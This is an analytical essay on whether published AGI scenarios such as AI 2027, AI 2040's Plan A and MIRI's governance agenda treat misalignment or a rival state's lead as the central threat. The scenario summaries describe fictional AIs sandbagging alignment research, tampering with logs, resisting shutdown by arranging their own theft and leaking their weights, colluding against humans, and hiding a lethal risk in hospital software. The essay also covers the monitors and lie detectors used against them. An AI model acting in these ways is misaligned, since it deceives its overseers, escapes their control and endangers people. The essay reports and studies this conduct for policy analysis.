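# Misalignment or Rival States: Which Threat AGI Scenarios Put First, and What They Recommend as a Result

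## The two threats and how to tell which one a scenario puts first

Scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI) describe how AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work might arrive, and what could follow. Research groups, think tanks and AI companies publish them, mostly to help governments prepare. The scenarios differ in which threat they treat as most serious. Some focus on AI systems escaping human control, while others focus on China or another rival state pulling ahead in AI and gaining power over everyone else.

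Both fears bear on the central decision in *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. In September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on its newest system, Agent-4, for most of its AI research. An older model, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4 and finds that adding random noise to copies of it makes them better at some tasks in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), as though Agent-4 had been spending effort on sabotaging that work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep flagging deception and takeover, though such probes give false alarms.

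OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build something more transparent, even if it is less capable. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Two months is a small lead in a scenario where OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

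The obvious remedy for either danger makes the other worse. If Agent-4 is working against the company, each further week of use gives it more influence over the systems that will replace it. But a pause may give China the lead with no benefit in return if Agent-4 is not a threat. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the same trade-off as a game between two countries, each of which picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying, both are more likely to accelerate. When the perceived risks are larger, they may accelerate anyway, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding misuse, misalignment or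 proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. So a government's best move in these models depends a good deal on which danger it thinks is bigger.

Some measures, such as better security against theft, help against both threats. In *AI 2027*, China steals an earlier OpenBrain model, which shortens the American lead and leaves less time for caution.

### What the terms mean

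Here, AGI means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at a human level or better. An example is Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain announces as AGI in July 2027 and which outperforms the company's typical employee. Definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Abraham and colleagues start from economic and military tasks, but their model also assumes that AGI is a discontinuous change with materially different payoffs from existing AI. That assumption makes AGI worth racing for before the analysis begins.

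Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, including chip design, military command and virology. In the racing branch of *AI 2027*, it arrives in December 2027, five months after the AGI announcement.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend. It can do this without plotting against them. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *AI 2027* distinguishes misalignment with scheming from misalignment without it. Agent-3 is misaligned in that it tries to look good to its overseers, while Agent-4 is "adversarially" misaligned and schemes against them.

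In misuse, by contrast, the AI does what it is told by a user who intends harm. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-3-mini obeys when outside evaluators adapt it to coach amateurs in building a biological weapon. A government that uses AI to repress its citizens or hack its neighbours also needs a system that follows orders, so progress on alignment does nothing to remove the rival-state threat and could well increase it.

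Loss of control means people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself onto servers its developers cannot find and keep running after they switch off the original. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

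Two authors who warn of "loss of control" can mean very different events, because definitions of the term differ in severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that the European code does not imply that the loss is permanent, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a loss with no clear path back. They propose three degrees: a deviation, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; a bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and a strict loss of control, which ends in human extinction.

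Misalignment is the usual cause of loss of control in scenarios, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that the literature often treats the two as closely related. Stix and colleagues include other causes, such as malfunctions unrelated to an AI's goals, which they argue might still occur if researchers solved alignment. Bengio and colleagues add that someone could deliberately instruct an AI to undermine control, or that people could lose control passively by relying on AI for too many decisions. Misalignment can also occur without loss of control, as it did with the coin-collecting agent.

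Rival advantage is the power an adversary state, usually China, gains over others by leading in AI. In an example from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese hackers might have been the first to use a model that finds and combines software flaws by itself, and might have used it to attack American infrastructure.

A rival taking the lead is different from war, and a scenario about a ruinous war over AI may contain no successful rival. The short version of AI 2027 names three ways for the international race to end, "war, a deal, or effective surrender", and in the third the leader gets its way without fighting. War is more likely to come from a state that fears falling behind. In the story, hawks in the Chinese leadership urge action against Taiwan because China is losing, and the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres in case America's lead comes under threat.

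First-mover advantage is the extra benefit that goes to whoever develops AGI first. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave the US Senate the example of a "wonder weapon", such as a sudden and decisive ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities in an enemy's computer systems. The United States could hold this advantage as easily as China could. A rival can also gain an advantage without being first, for instance by adopting slightly weaker AI faster.

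How long the benefit lasts also matters. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from advantages that reinforce themselves until the leader is economically dominant. Much of the case for putting a rival first depends on the second kind, or its military equivalent, because a lead that fades in two years would hardly justify a serious risk from an untrustworthy AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage would itself endanger American security.

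### Who writes the scenarios

Two groups wrote much of this work. The first is AI-safety forecasters, who try to predict how AI will develop and worry most about keeping it under human control. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. It has since written further scenarios, including AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind.

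The second group works at defense and foreign-policy think tanks and tends to start from states and their relative power. RAND is the largest presence in this field, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation held a workshop whose report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, lists attacks by malicious users of AI separately from the economic and military decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly.

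The first group does not always put misalignment first, nor does the second always put China first. Anthropic, a company founded around AI safety, puts a Chinese lead first in its 2028 scenarios and discusses weaker safety practices largely as a consequence of a close race. RAND's work covers both dangers. A RAND text reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025) describes eight scenarios, including "Cold War 2", which considers how decentralised AGI development could empower China and other US rivals, and "The Corked Bottle", in which a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

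Some authors rank neither threat first. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs both an arrangement in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI and enough stability between competing powers to build it. The groups also share people and funders. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, and Abraham and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, as a donor to their centre at RAND.

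### Three questions to ask of a scenario

The author's employer is a poor guide to which threat a scenario puts first, so it is better to look at the text. Which threat must be present for the decisive choice to arise? Do the good and bad outcomes differ mainly in how people dealt with misalignment or in how they dealt with rival states? Which threat do most of the recommendations address?

A danger that is the answer to all three questions is the scenario's central threat. A side risk is mentioned but neither changes the course of the plot nor shapes most of the recommendations. Terrorist use of Agent-3-mini is a side risk because the evaluators' findings alarm the government, but the choice between racing and slowing down does not depend on them. A danger is absent if it is never mentioned, as when a paper on chip exports does not discuss whether the exporting country can control its own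 AI.

*AI 2027* shows that the answers take some judgement. Misalignment drives its plot, and the rival makes the right choice harder, though one could argue that the rival drives the plot because China's progress puts pressure on OpenBrain throughout. Without DeepCent, the safety team would have a much easier case to make, but the decision would remain, since OpenBrain would still have American competitors and its leaders would still lose power by slowing down. If Agent-4 were trustworthy, there would be no reason to stop and so no decision to make.

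Misalignment also decides the racing branch, which ends with the AI killing everyone. In the other branch, researchers bring the AI under control, leaving a small committee in command of a superintelligence. This turns out well partly because the committee behaves decently, so concentrated human power is arguably as important in that branch as misalignment.

*AI 2027* says little on the third question. It says that neither ending is a recommendation, and although it favors slowing down over racing, it leaves policy proposals for later work. Misalignment is still the central threat by any reasonable reading, but that classification is based on the story rather than on policy recommendations.

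In other documents, the answers point to different threats. An author might write a story about an AI that escapes control, then recommend export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad, because a longer lead over China might allow more time for safety research. The story would be about misalignment, but the recommendations would mostly address a rival state. Recommendations can also differ from the story because governments know how to restrict chip sales but can't set a neural network's goals. When a document contains several scenarios, the first two answers can change between them even though one list of recommendations covers them all. In such cases, reporting the answers separately is more informative than giving the document one label. The recommendations matter most to readers who want to know what the authors think governments should do.

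### Emphasis and probability

None of this shows how likely the authors think the central threat is. They may focus on it because they expect it, because it would be catastrophic, because others neglect it, or because policy could address it.

*AI 2027* is closest to an account of what its authors expect, since they give "predictive accuracy" as their goal. But when they published it, 2027 was only their single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. If a scenario depends on ten events, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). So a detailed scenario can be the best guess at every step and still be unlikely as a whole, whether it is about Chinese dominance or rogue AI.

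The more natural reason to pay attention to loss of control is its severity. Bengio and colleagues say its likelihood is uncertain and its severity potentially extreme, and report that some experts find human extinction plausible while others think such outcomes implausible. Someone who thought loss of control had a few percent chance of happening could reasonably build a whole scenario around it.

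A scenario may also put a threat first because planners have neglected it. A defense ministry with detailed plans for a crisis over Taiwan and none for a rogue AI may learn more from a story about the rogue AI, even if its staff consider the Taiwan crisis far more probable.

Scenario writers also choose what to emphasize based on what could help policymakers act. Stix and colleagues focus on where people deploy an AI system, what resources it can access and what it has permission to do, because policymakers can act on these today, while researchers still understand little about how an AI's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They argue that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat at some point, but they give no numerical estimate and do not assess how likely particular scenarios are. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, says it chose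 its scenarios on advanced AI "not only for plausibility" but also as diverse starting points for testing policies, so the set will include some futures that CFG considers improbable.

A report that omits a threat has not necessarily dismissed it. The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and has no category for one state's lead over another. Its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, and the report's stated focus is risks from the most capable AI systems. The missing category probably reflects that remit, and is not a finding that a rival's lead is unlikely or harmless.

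## Scenarios in which misalignment is the central threat

Authors who put misalignment first argue that a country gains nothing by being first to build an AI it cannot control. A superintelligence would be so useful that companies and governments would give it their research, security and eventually weapons, so its goals would decide much of what happened next, whichever country had built it. Its developers cannot write those goals in directly. They train the system on tasks and reward what looks like success, and outside a fairly narrow range of checkable tasks, an answer that only appears honest can earn the same reward as an honest one.

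In scenarios where misalignment is the central threat, a rival state is dangerous mainly because it gives people a reason to ignore warnings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and human extinction as the likely result. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to race to build superintelligence first.

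The argument weakens as the odds of keeping control improve. In an invented example, a rushed project has a 30% chance of losing control of its AI, a careful one has a 10% chance, and an American slowdown gives a rushing China the lead half the time. If the United States rushes, it comes first and keeps control 70% of the time. If it slows down alone, that figure falls to 45%, and China comes first and keeps control 35% of the time. Racing is therefore better for anyone who thinks a Chinese-led world would be as bad as losing control. Slowing down alone is better only for someone who thinks a Chinese-led world would be at least 71% as good as an American-led one. But if both countries slow down and keep their relative positions, the American figure rises to 90%, which is better than racing whatever one thinks of China. This helps explain why several of these authors propose a deal.

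### *AI 2027* up to the choice

In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people, including US Vice President Vance, have read his team's first scenario. China plays a large part in the plot but never clearly takes the lead. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary nationalises AI research and starts gathering chips at a secure site beside a nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence agencies prepare to steal an OpenBrain model and expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would then tighten its security.

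In AI 2027, Chinese hackers steal the AI model Agent-2 in February 2027. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and finish in less than two hours. The US President authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, a Chinese AI company, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

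The theft also changes who works at OpenBrain. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the security team and then requires clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they would leak. Later the company puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, partly because the risk of Chinese infiltration is so high. So by the time anyone doubts Agent-4's loyalty, fear of China has removed some of the people most likely to object and helped give Agent-4 control of the company's defences.

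By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but *AI 2027* projects that the gap will grow, because DeepCent's AIs multiply the speed of its research by 10 while OpenBrain's multiply it by 25, and new export restrictions will slow DeepCent further. American officials still plan mostly for losing the race. A much smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue, which officials consider unlikely, and even in that case the intelligence agencies worry most that the AI might ally with a foreign adversary. Chinese overtures about arms control produce no agreement.

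Agent-4 arrives in September. It does most tasks as told, but it underperforms on the small share of alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team cannot prove this. Part of the evidence comes from adversarial models that researchers built deliberately, which stayed adversarial through training without being detected. This shows that OpenBrain would probably miss a scheming AI, but not that Agent-4 is one.

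In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The American tech industry and intelligence agencies answer that the United States is in an arms race and has to be first. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 in both endings, for racing in one and for slowing down in the other.

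### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5. The new system offers the committee untraceable cyberattacks on China and a decisive victory in the arms race, and the committee gives it more autonomy.

DeepCent is now three months behind. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and his own researchers have made him fear misalignment too, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. Weeks earlier, the case against stopping was that China was too close. The lead has since grown, but nobody has used any of it to be more cautious. This weakens the idea that a longer lead over China would give safety researchers more time.

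In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and senior officers put aside their discomfort at taking people out of the loop. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs direct robot factories. By the end of the year these factories produce a million new robots a month, which gives the AIs the physical power they lacked.

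DeepCent's model is also misaligned, and it secretly agrees with Agent-5 to cooperate against the humans. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and work for the good of everyone. International monitors confirm that America replaces its chips. But Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The inspection works well enough, but the monitors can only check which system is running, not its goals, so a treaty offers little protection once the negotiators depend on AIs they cannot trust.

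The summary of *AI 2027* describes the race with China as an "excuse" that the AI uses to spread, and adds that the humans wanted to deploy it widely anyway. Agent-5 also offers profits, new medicines and excellent advice. According to the full text, the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Even so, China comes up at nearly every point where people might have stopped: the committee's vote, the grant of autonomy, the refusal of a pause and the handover of weapons. Without a Chinese rival, competition between American companies might still have kept Agent-4 running, but it is harder to see why generals would have hurried to arm its successor.

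### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies contradict one another. A new lie detector helps the researchers work out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries that people could have used to understand it, and OpenBrain shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it has to reason in plain English, so researchers can read its plans. By January 2028, they have used it to develop an aligned successor.

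Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so DeepCent catches up. To recover, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. This is possible only because the United States starts with about 70%, partly because of export controls on chips. The slowdown therefore relies on a policy that people usually defend as a way to beat China.

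China asks for a mutual slowdown in December 2027 and considers going to war if it can't get one. Both countries have been working on the technical means to enforce a deal, but neither wants to appear to give in or is convinced that the other would comply, so they do nothing. Two months later, Safer-3 lays out three options for the President: hold back and let China overtake, race hard, or compromise. He chooses to race hard, under the slogan "We win, they lose." By April, OpenBrain is building superintelligence. Some of its alignment researchers are begging for more time, but they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind. The slowdown has lasted a few months, and the last step is much the same gamble as in the race ending, with better odds.

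China takes the gamble too. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method, which fails. American diplomats later warn their Chinese counterparts, who suspect a trick. In July 2028 the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government for a share of the resources in space. A public peace treaty conceals the bargain, and in 2030 the AIs on both sides help stage a bloodless coup in China. Other countries then join a world government that the United States controls under United Nations branding.

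This ending requires American chips to make up for months of delay, Chinese leaders who are considering war to hold back while American cyberattacks slow their research by 40%, and China's AI to be disloyal. If that AI had been loyal to Beijing, Washington could not have made a deal with it, and each hostile government would have had its own superintelligence to use against the other. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, presents the ending as a likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, not as a recommendation. But a Chinese official who read it might well conclude that even the cautious version of American policy ends in regime change, which is what the General Secretary fears in the other branch.

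Misalignment remains the central threat when the two endings are read in full. The rivalry settles a different matter, namely who governs the survivors.

### When American companies are close behind

The 2026 variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two close American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and has Agent-4 resist when people try to shut it down.

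At first, competition makes things worse. The companies rush their agents to market, and NeuroMorph's agent removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software, which kills four intensive-care patients. The logs show that the agent knew about the risk and didn't mention it. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris, which kept its AI's reasoning readable longer than the others did, uses NeuroMorph's research to train a system called Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned.

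Elara-3 gives Washington an option it lacks in the original story. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders the two AIs to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its logs, but the President can still act on suspicion. Another company has a system that could take over, so shutting Agent-4 down no longer means leaving the frontier. Competitors are also quicker than OpenBrain's leaders to take bad news about OpenBrain seriously, and the leak pushes Elaris and NeuroMorph into a merger.

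China's role also changes. Agent-4 foresees the shutdown and lets Chinese hackers steal it. It then allies with DeepCent's model, which pulls ahead of every American system within weeks. Agent-4 leaks its own weights, the trained numbers that let anyone with enough chips run it, and tells foreign leaders that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, cautiously begin to use it. An Iranian drone swarm strikes an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The misaligned AI here exploits other countries' fear of America, rather than American fear of China as in the original scenario.

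The misaligned AIs estimate that a takeover has only a 10% chance of succeeding, so they bargain. Humanity survives, but the Chinese model permanently gets half of space and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. To enforce the accompanying arms-control treaty, governments begin by switching off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power.

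Comparing the two stories does not show how much of the better result comes from having more companies, because the variant also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the US government reacts somewhat more competently. Misalignment again creates the decisive choice and accounts for most of what humanity loses. The variant offers little to answer the third question, because it explores how a close race might unfold and does not propose a programme for governments.

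### Concentrated power

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, humans keep control of AI, but only ten to twenty people hold that control. Some members of the Oversight Committee fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because an AI whose reasoning others can read would struggle to hide a secret loyalty. Better alignment does not remove the danger of a coup, because an obedient superintelligence would make one easier. The plotters would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or even their original allies.

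Kokotajlo's team and the people around it have come to treat concentration of power as a threat nearly as serious as misalignment. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, likewise lists "permanent techno-oligarchy" alongside the end of the world as a result of an uncontrolled race. He co-wrote the first scenario and contributed some writing to its sequel, but he speaks only for himself.

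Adding this second threat weakens the case for simply ensuring that America wins. People fear a Chinese lead partly because it would give a few unaccountable rulers overwhelming power, but a few unaccountable people in Washington or San Francisco could hold the same power.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action, whereas the earlier scenario forecast one. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the dangers that a slower pace is supposed to reduce: losing control of AI, governments having too little time to make policy, power concentrating in a few countries and companies, and massive job loss. A rival state's lead appears on this list only as one form of concentrated power.

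The plan depends on a verified slowdown between two countries that expect each other to cheat. They first pause new training, then take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. Existing chips are harder to control, but the team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, since most sit in enormous data centres and sales records help to locate the rest. All these chips go to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to get ready. Companies must also share their algorithms, though not the weights of their best models.

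Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people and set them to work on alignment. Nobody needs to trust these AIs fully, because they run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries, including China, watch everything they do. Aligned AIs are given a few critical powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, only around 2040, when people are very confident in the results, and superintelligence follows soon after.

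The plan limits economic growth for similar reasons. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America would be nine times bigger than China after ten years and could crush it. The countries therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them monitor.

To deter cheating, each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move on the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips before losing them. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, classes it as a version of MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Destroying the chips matters because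 Plan A adds a great many of them over the decade, and if they survived the end of the deal, the race would restart faster than before.

Alexander gives three reasons not to go slower still. First, treaties don't last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Second, inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips. The team calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, and verification would fail once a university-sized computer could train a dangerous AI.

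*AI 2040* also sketches plans that its team likes less than Plan A. Timewell's *ai 2040 forecast explained* identifies Plan B as sabotaging China. The team's earlier scenario gives some reason to doubt that this would work. In it, cyberattacks barely hurt DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2, and even a 40% reduction in China's pace does not give the alignment researchers the time they ask for. Plan S is a shutdown of frontier development. The team has some sympathy for it, and considers it the better choice for anyone who thinks that a deal would be stable and that more capable AIs would not help much with safety research, but guesses that a shutdown would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the team also gives Plan A about a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. The risk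 of collapse is therefore a weak reason to prefer Plan A to Plan S, unless the ten years produce enough alignment research to make a later collapse less dangerous.

The three-question test gives a mixed result here. The danger of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (AI improving itself at an accelerating pace) makes the deal necessary, and in the good outcome people solve alignment and share power widely. Yet most of the detailed provisions deal with a rival that might cheat. Buteau, in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads the whole document as an argument that AI governance has to become a treaty about computing power. Misalignment is the central threat if the recommendations are judged by their purpose, even though the measures alone would suggest that the document is about China.

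### Four futures and a halt

MIRI's technical governance team published its agenda in May 2025. It contains about 400 research questions, grouped mainly under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use it to halt frontier work everywhere. In the second, the US government runs a national project to build advanced AI first and gain control over AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", progress is slow because countries threaten to wreck each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates each scenario on four risks:

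| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The American project gets a high rating for this risk, another sign that these authors do not regard an American victory as safe in itself. To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead of China and other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building a misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home.

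MIRI favours a halt because it thinks researchers have little understanding of how these systems work and no robust way to control them, and that gaining both could take decades. The agenda's risk ratings are the team's judgements, and they assume each scenario has come about. The low ratings for a halt therefore don't reflect the chance of failing to achieve one, though the agenda lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback. A halt that half the world ignored would presumably carry risks closer to those of one of the other scenarios.

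The first question hardly applies to MIRI's document, which has no plot. Misalignment is clearly the central threat by the second and third questions, because loss of control is the main reason MIRI ranks the scenarios as it does, and most of the research it wants concerns the ability to stop.

How these works treat China depends largely on how long they expect alignment to take. The harder they think alignment is, the more cooperation they need from China, which others regard as the main threat. In the slowdown ending of the 2025 scenario, alignment takes a few months, so America can pause alone and catch up afterwards. Plan A allows roughly a decade, which is longer than any plausible lead, so it needs a treaty. MIRI thinks alignment might take decades and wants a treaty that stops development altogether.

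### Would the two governments agree?

Critics object that neither government would behave as these plans require. The team calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which a Lawfare podcast host describes as testing a proposal by thoroughly outlining how it may work in practice. Friedman argues that Plan A tests the inspections this way but simply assumes the political transformation on which the policy depends, which a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot do.

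Plan A's defenders largely concede this about the United States. Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story by design, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. The team expects the leading AI companies to oppose the deal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that presidential candidates would connect AI with China at all. The commenter also thinks that a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands.

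The team defends its assumption about China by arguing that Beijing shares some of Washington's worries about the speed of AI and also worries that it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the American lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Chinese models to have comparable capabilities soon, and a country that has caught up gains less from a tie. It also reports that the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. This was only one meeting, two years before Plan A, but the actual negotiators did not arrive with the shared fear that the plan relies on.

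Kokotajlo's team also imagined less cooperative governments in its 2025 forecast, AI 2027. China seeks some kind of agreement in both of the forecast's endings, and the clearest refusal comes from an American president who thinks he is winning. If that is right, a large American lead makes China more willing to sign an agreement and the United States less willing.

Another reply is that a deal has drawbacks but racing is worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) admits that its proposed treaty would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It argues that the treaty is still worth pursuing because of the danger of racing to superintelligence, which gives readers who consider that danger small no reason to accept the drawbacks.

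According to Friedman, individual members of the team give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. Alexander answers that it should serve as a minimum standard, and that politicians who reject it ought to explain where their own policy leads and why that would be better. He also expects governments to look for a ready-made plan once a crisis makes the danger obvious. MIRI asks for less at the start. It argues in its agenda that countries could now build the ability to halt, and decide later whether to use it, and that monitoring would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. A government that doubts the danger of misalignment might still want those benefits, but it would have to open its data centres to inspectors from its main rival.

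## Scenarios in which a rival state's lead is the central threat

Authors who most fear a rival state often want talks with China too, but they want the United States to have a large lead first. They generally assume that powerful AI will do what its owners tell it, and so will make whichever government controls it stronger in research, espionage and war. Their main concern is therefore which government controls it.

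Anthropic bases much of its case against a Chinese lead on repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, which has limited their reach, and AI could remove that limit. In Xinjiang the Chinese state already combines facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Some dictatorships have ended because police refused orders or soldiers changed sides, and one that no longer needed police or soldiers might last indefinitely. People who put misalignment first because its effects could be permanent also have some reason to worry about this outcome, which requires no technical failure.

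The other argument for a lead is that it makes everything else easier to negotiate. Anthropic calls it a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends a longer American lead, both to buy time for managing risks and to increase leverage in international talks. The Carnegie Endowment adds that authoritarian regimes are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so a race they led would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. Someone who worries mainly about accidents could want America ahead for that reason alone.

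All of this depends on people being able to control the AI, which authors who put misalignment first doubt. The bargaining argument also requires a leader who still wants a deal once he is ahead, unlike the American president in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page monograph that is an early and prominent statement of the view that a rival state's lead is the central threat. Fortune (2025) reports that his essays and papers were circulating among AI safety researchers before he joined OpenAI. There he worked on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about security.

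According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Washington's general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular after 2021 and 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies three ideas that became popular in policy circles: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good. Together they supported a strategy of using chips to hold China back. The strategy needs all three ideas, since a lead in something distant, gradual or easily copied would not justify the same haste.

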